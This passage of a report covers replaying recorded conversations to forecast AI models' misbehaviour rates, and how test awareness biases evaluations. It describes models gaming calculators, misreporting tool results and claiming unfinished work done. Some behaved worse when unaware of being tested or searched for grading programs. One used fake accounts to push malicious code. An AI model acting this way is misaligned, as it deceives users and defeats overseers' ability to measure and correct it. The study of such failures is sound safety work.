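| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
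| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which a developer could have used as a warning before release. But the replay underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. It predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, and the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

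### Predicting the direction of change

The replay was more reliable than the suite of hard prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For harmful content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (by a factor of at least 1.5), while the hard prompts got 7 right. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The replay's only error among the large changes was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became 1.7 times as common when the replay had predicted a fall.

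The replay's advantage over the hard prompts is less certain than it appears from the scores. The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and the replay was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same method, in either direction, about one time in 16. Three of the five cases also concerned extremist content. The hard prompts had not elicited such content from any of the four models, so they predicted no change in all three cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. Missing this content is a real weakness of a small suite, but the three errors share a cause and so are not independent evidence that the replay is better.

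A constant bias in the replay affects the predicted direction of change less than the predicted rate. For harassment, the forecasts for the three newer models were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, each a little over half the real rates of 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. The predicted direction came from comparing one replayed rate with another, so an error that affected both equally would cancel.

### The test against unchanged rates

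The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would beat this, and they registered the prediction publicly along with the scoring rule. If the forecast is p, and K of N real replies are failures, the score is:

score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The formula measures how improbable the real count was according to the forecast, so it heavily penalises a forecast near zero for something that happens often.

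The replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the prediction. A few behaviours largely determined the average. Compared with the other method, the replay did best on misreported tool results and worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods' average scores would have been almost equal.

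Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. The replay was closer than that prediction to the real rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But this comparison groups behaviours by their outcome, and the first group contains exactly those for which predicting no change was badly wrong. A developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

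The registered comparison with the hard prompts covered nine kinds of harmful content. To convert the hard prompts' scores into rates, the researchers fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results for three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the line for non-violent wrongdoing predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4.

The result of this comparison changed as the researchers revised their work:

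| Version of the analysis | Behaviours for which the replay scored better | Probability of so large an average advantage by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release, in March | 7 of 9 | 13% |
| Forecasts from an improved replay, in April | 8 of 9 | 0.6% |
| After correcting errors in the analysis | 6 of 9 | 4.7% |

The researchers made the April forecasts after the release of GPT-5.4 but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They found the errors after they knew the results, and they say the final figure should not count as confirmation. The only forecasts made before the release had an advantage that could easily be due to chance.

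### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the conversations have changed since the recording or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be its rate of misbehaviour when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) its rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then:

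forecast error = r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The ratio in the left-hand brackets measures the effect of using older conversations by comparing two replays of the same model. The ratio in the right-hand brackets measures how faithful the replay is by comparing it with reality for the same model and period. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

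The largest errors came mainly from unfaithful replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, using older conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the replay itself. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies among some 200,000, and the 95% Poisson interval for a count of three extends only to 4.4 per 100,000.

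Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since changed this. Before a release, a developer can check a replay's fidelity by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its real failure rates, which are already known. The check doesn't cover behaviour that only the new model shows.

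### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Unlike the rest of the method, the audit in step 3 doesn't depend on a list of known failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know about it in advance. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

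For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. To derive that limit, they assumed that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A behaviour at the limit would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing at least one of the new kinds was at most 5%.

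The assumption about the audit is the weak part, because the evidence for it is one fairly common behaviour that people found in retrospect, when they already knew it existed.

### Changes in use between releases

People's requests change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues measured each behaviour's weekly rate and found that the median behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. A new release made more difference only for the largest changes. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all the variation came from users.

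The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, which can cover more kinds of request. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Even those will contain few requests for tasks that only the new model can do, such as booking flights if earlier models could not. World events, new tools and school holidays can also change what users ask. The successful forecasts covered successive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work as well after a sudden jump in what models can do.

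### Imitating tools

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. A single run can include hundreds of these actions, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which the tester usually can't restore. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, as when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

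Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It has four aids:

- The simulator can see the original run. If the new agent repeats a command, it can return the recorded response, including temporary faults such as a lost connection.
- It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the conversation, and it can run commands there when they don't need the network.
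- A database of past commands and responses from other conversations shows it what each tool's output normally looks like.
- It can read from network services but not change anything on them.

The team tested the imitation on coding runs by OpenAI's own employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four.

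This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 could not distinguish the two, but a more capable agent might. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge may have failed to detect some of its mistakes. The original run helps least when the new agent takes a very different path, which is also when new kinds of failure seem most likely.

The failure rates are a more direct check. The team used about 120,000 runs of employees' use for which it had the complete code. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of its real ones. From the same runs, the team predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories as a coding agent inside the company. The paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the test of forecasting with simulated tools is incomplete.

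### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

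Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly how common a failure is, but not to choose reliably between two similar models.

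In a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) cover five OpenAI models and examine the forecast errors more closely. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

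The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to tool use and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the others. That ratio must depend heavily on how they calculated it, because the average error over all eight forms of misalignment, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. Poor forecasts of these behaviours from WildChat are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

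Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to identify without it. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model was hiding its doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models they could compare, the resulting ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes scenarios. They don't know whether this is because good behaviour in ordinary chats goes together with good behaviour in dangerous situations, or because Petri's scores largely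 reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could share any preference GPT-5.4 has for OpenAI's style.

### Bias from recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and this evaluation awareness causes an error that more trials can't reduce. Suppose a model fails in 1 run in 10,000 when it suspects a test and in 10 in 10,000 when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real ones:

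rate in the test = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 10,000

rate in real use = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 per 10,000

Ten million test runs would give a precise estimate, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.0 per 10,000, but the estimate would be one fifth of the real rate.

Replay reduces this bias if the replayed conversations seem as natural to the model as real ones. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test, searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched it for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded.

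| Source of the runs | Detector says "test" | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secret scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs on every traditional test it was tried on. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

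A test can be recognisable without the model thinking about being tested while it works. The detector identified nearly every AIME run, but the model hardly ever reasoned about being graded in those runs. The average for the scheming tests also doesn't show the large differences between them. More than half of the scheming runs came from one test, in which the model could sabotage safety research, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 44% of that test's runs. In 13 of the other 14 tests, it did so in at most 4% of runs.

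Replayed and real conversations looked almost equally natural to GPT-5.2, but this result covers only ordinary ChatGPT conversations and one model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that when agents use tools, replay has the same problem as other tests, because inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial. Better models are better at noticing these inconsistencies, so a replay that seemed natural to one model may not seem natural to the next.

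### Growing suspicion in newer models

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk in which Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research said that models' awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for the grading program during the test.

A year later the figures were much higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show whether the model believed this or how the suspicion affected its actions, but it does mean that testers have very few runs in which the model had no such thought.

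Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that allow overseers to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. Replay's graders read the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty. If future models reason less openly, the graders will miss more failures both before and after release, and the forecasts could still appear accurate.

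Anthropic checks both a model's internal states and its words for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators linked an internal sense of being tested to a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit runs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the measured failure rate.

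### Better or worse behaviour under test

A common fear is that models behave well only while they think somebody is watching, and a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence for this. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that models took more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from their reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added such thoughts.

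A more recent OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. In both, an agent partway through a long task met a warning and had to decide whether to respect it. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

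The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its data, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose improved the results substantially, and stating a wrong one made them substantially worse.

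The direction of the bias can therefore differ between tests, so a tester can't assume that real behaviour is worse and add a safety margin. The real situations only roughly matched the test, and part of the gap may be because the test had harder cases. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test could help rank models even though its success rates were wrong.

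*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one task. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement has no effect.

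A model's awareness of being tested can also make an apparent improvement hard to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests of similar behaviour, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Better training may explain the improvement, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

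Training a model not to mention tests would not solve the problem. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce a model's awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study also sometimes suspected a test during real work, so a good replay should reproduce that suspicion as often as it occurs in real use. A test that removed it completely could be biased too.

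### One reply at a time

Williams and colleagues have the new model generate only the next reply in each conversation, so the earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model tends to lead users gradually into a dangerous dependence on it, the replay will show each small step, but not how users respond or what the new model does after that. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned failures that a grader can recognise in a single reply.

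The restriction may matter more for agents. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as real runs, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a harmful outcome. For coding agents, the replay continues through the agent's tool calls until the end of its turn, so it covers more than a single message but not a project that lasts for days.

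OpenAI's limit of about one in 200,000 messages is still far too high to detect the once-in-10-million failure discussed earlier. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to recorded use. LASER, a tool described in OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, could help select these conversations. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the ones most worth testing. To estimate a failure rate, the tester would still have to know how much more likely each conversation was to be selected by the tool than by random sampling.

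### Similar work elsewhere

No other company appears to have published forecasts of this kind and checked them after release. A full replication needs private conversations from before and after a release, so only the companies that run the models can attempt one. Williams and colleagues urge other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' failures, which would show whether WildChat predicts failures only for OpenAI's models.

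Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some test scenarios from records of its own internal use and supports them with realistic infrastructure. This should make the scenarios harder for a model to recognise as tests, but the company would have to weight them by how often they occur to get a failure rate for real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

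Ivanov, an independent researcher, reports building tests for scheming, called LURE, that models could not distinguish from real use. Such tests could show how a model behaves in a dangerous situation when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, but not how often such situations arise.
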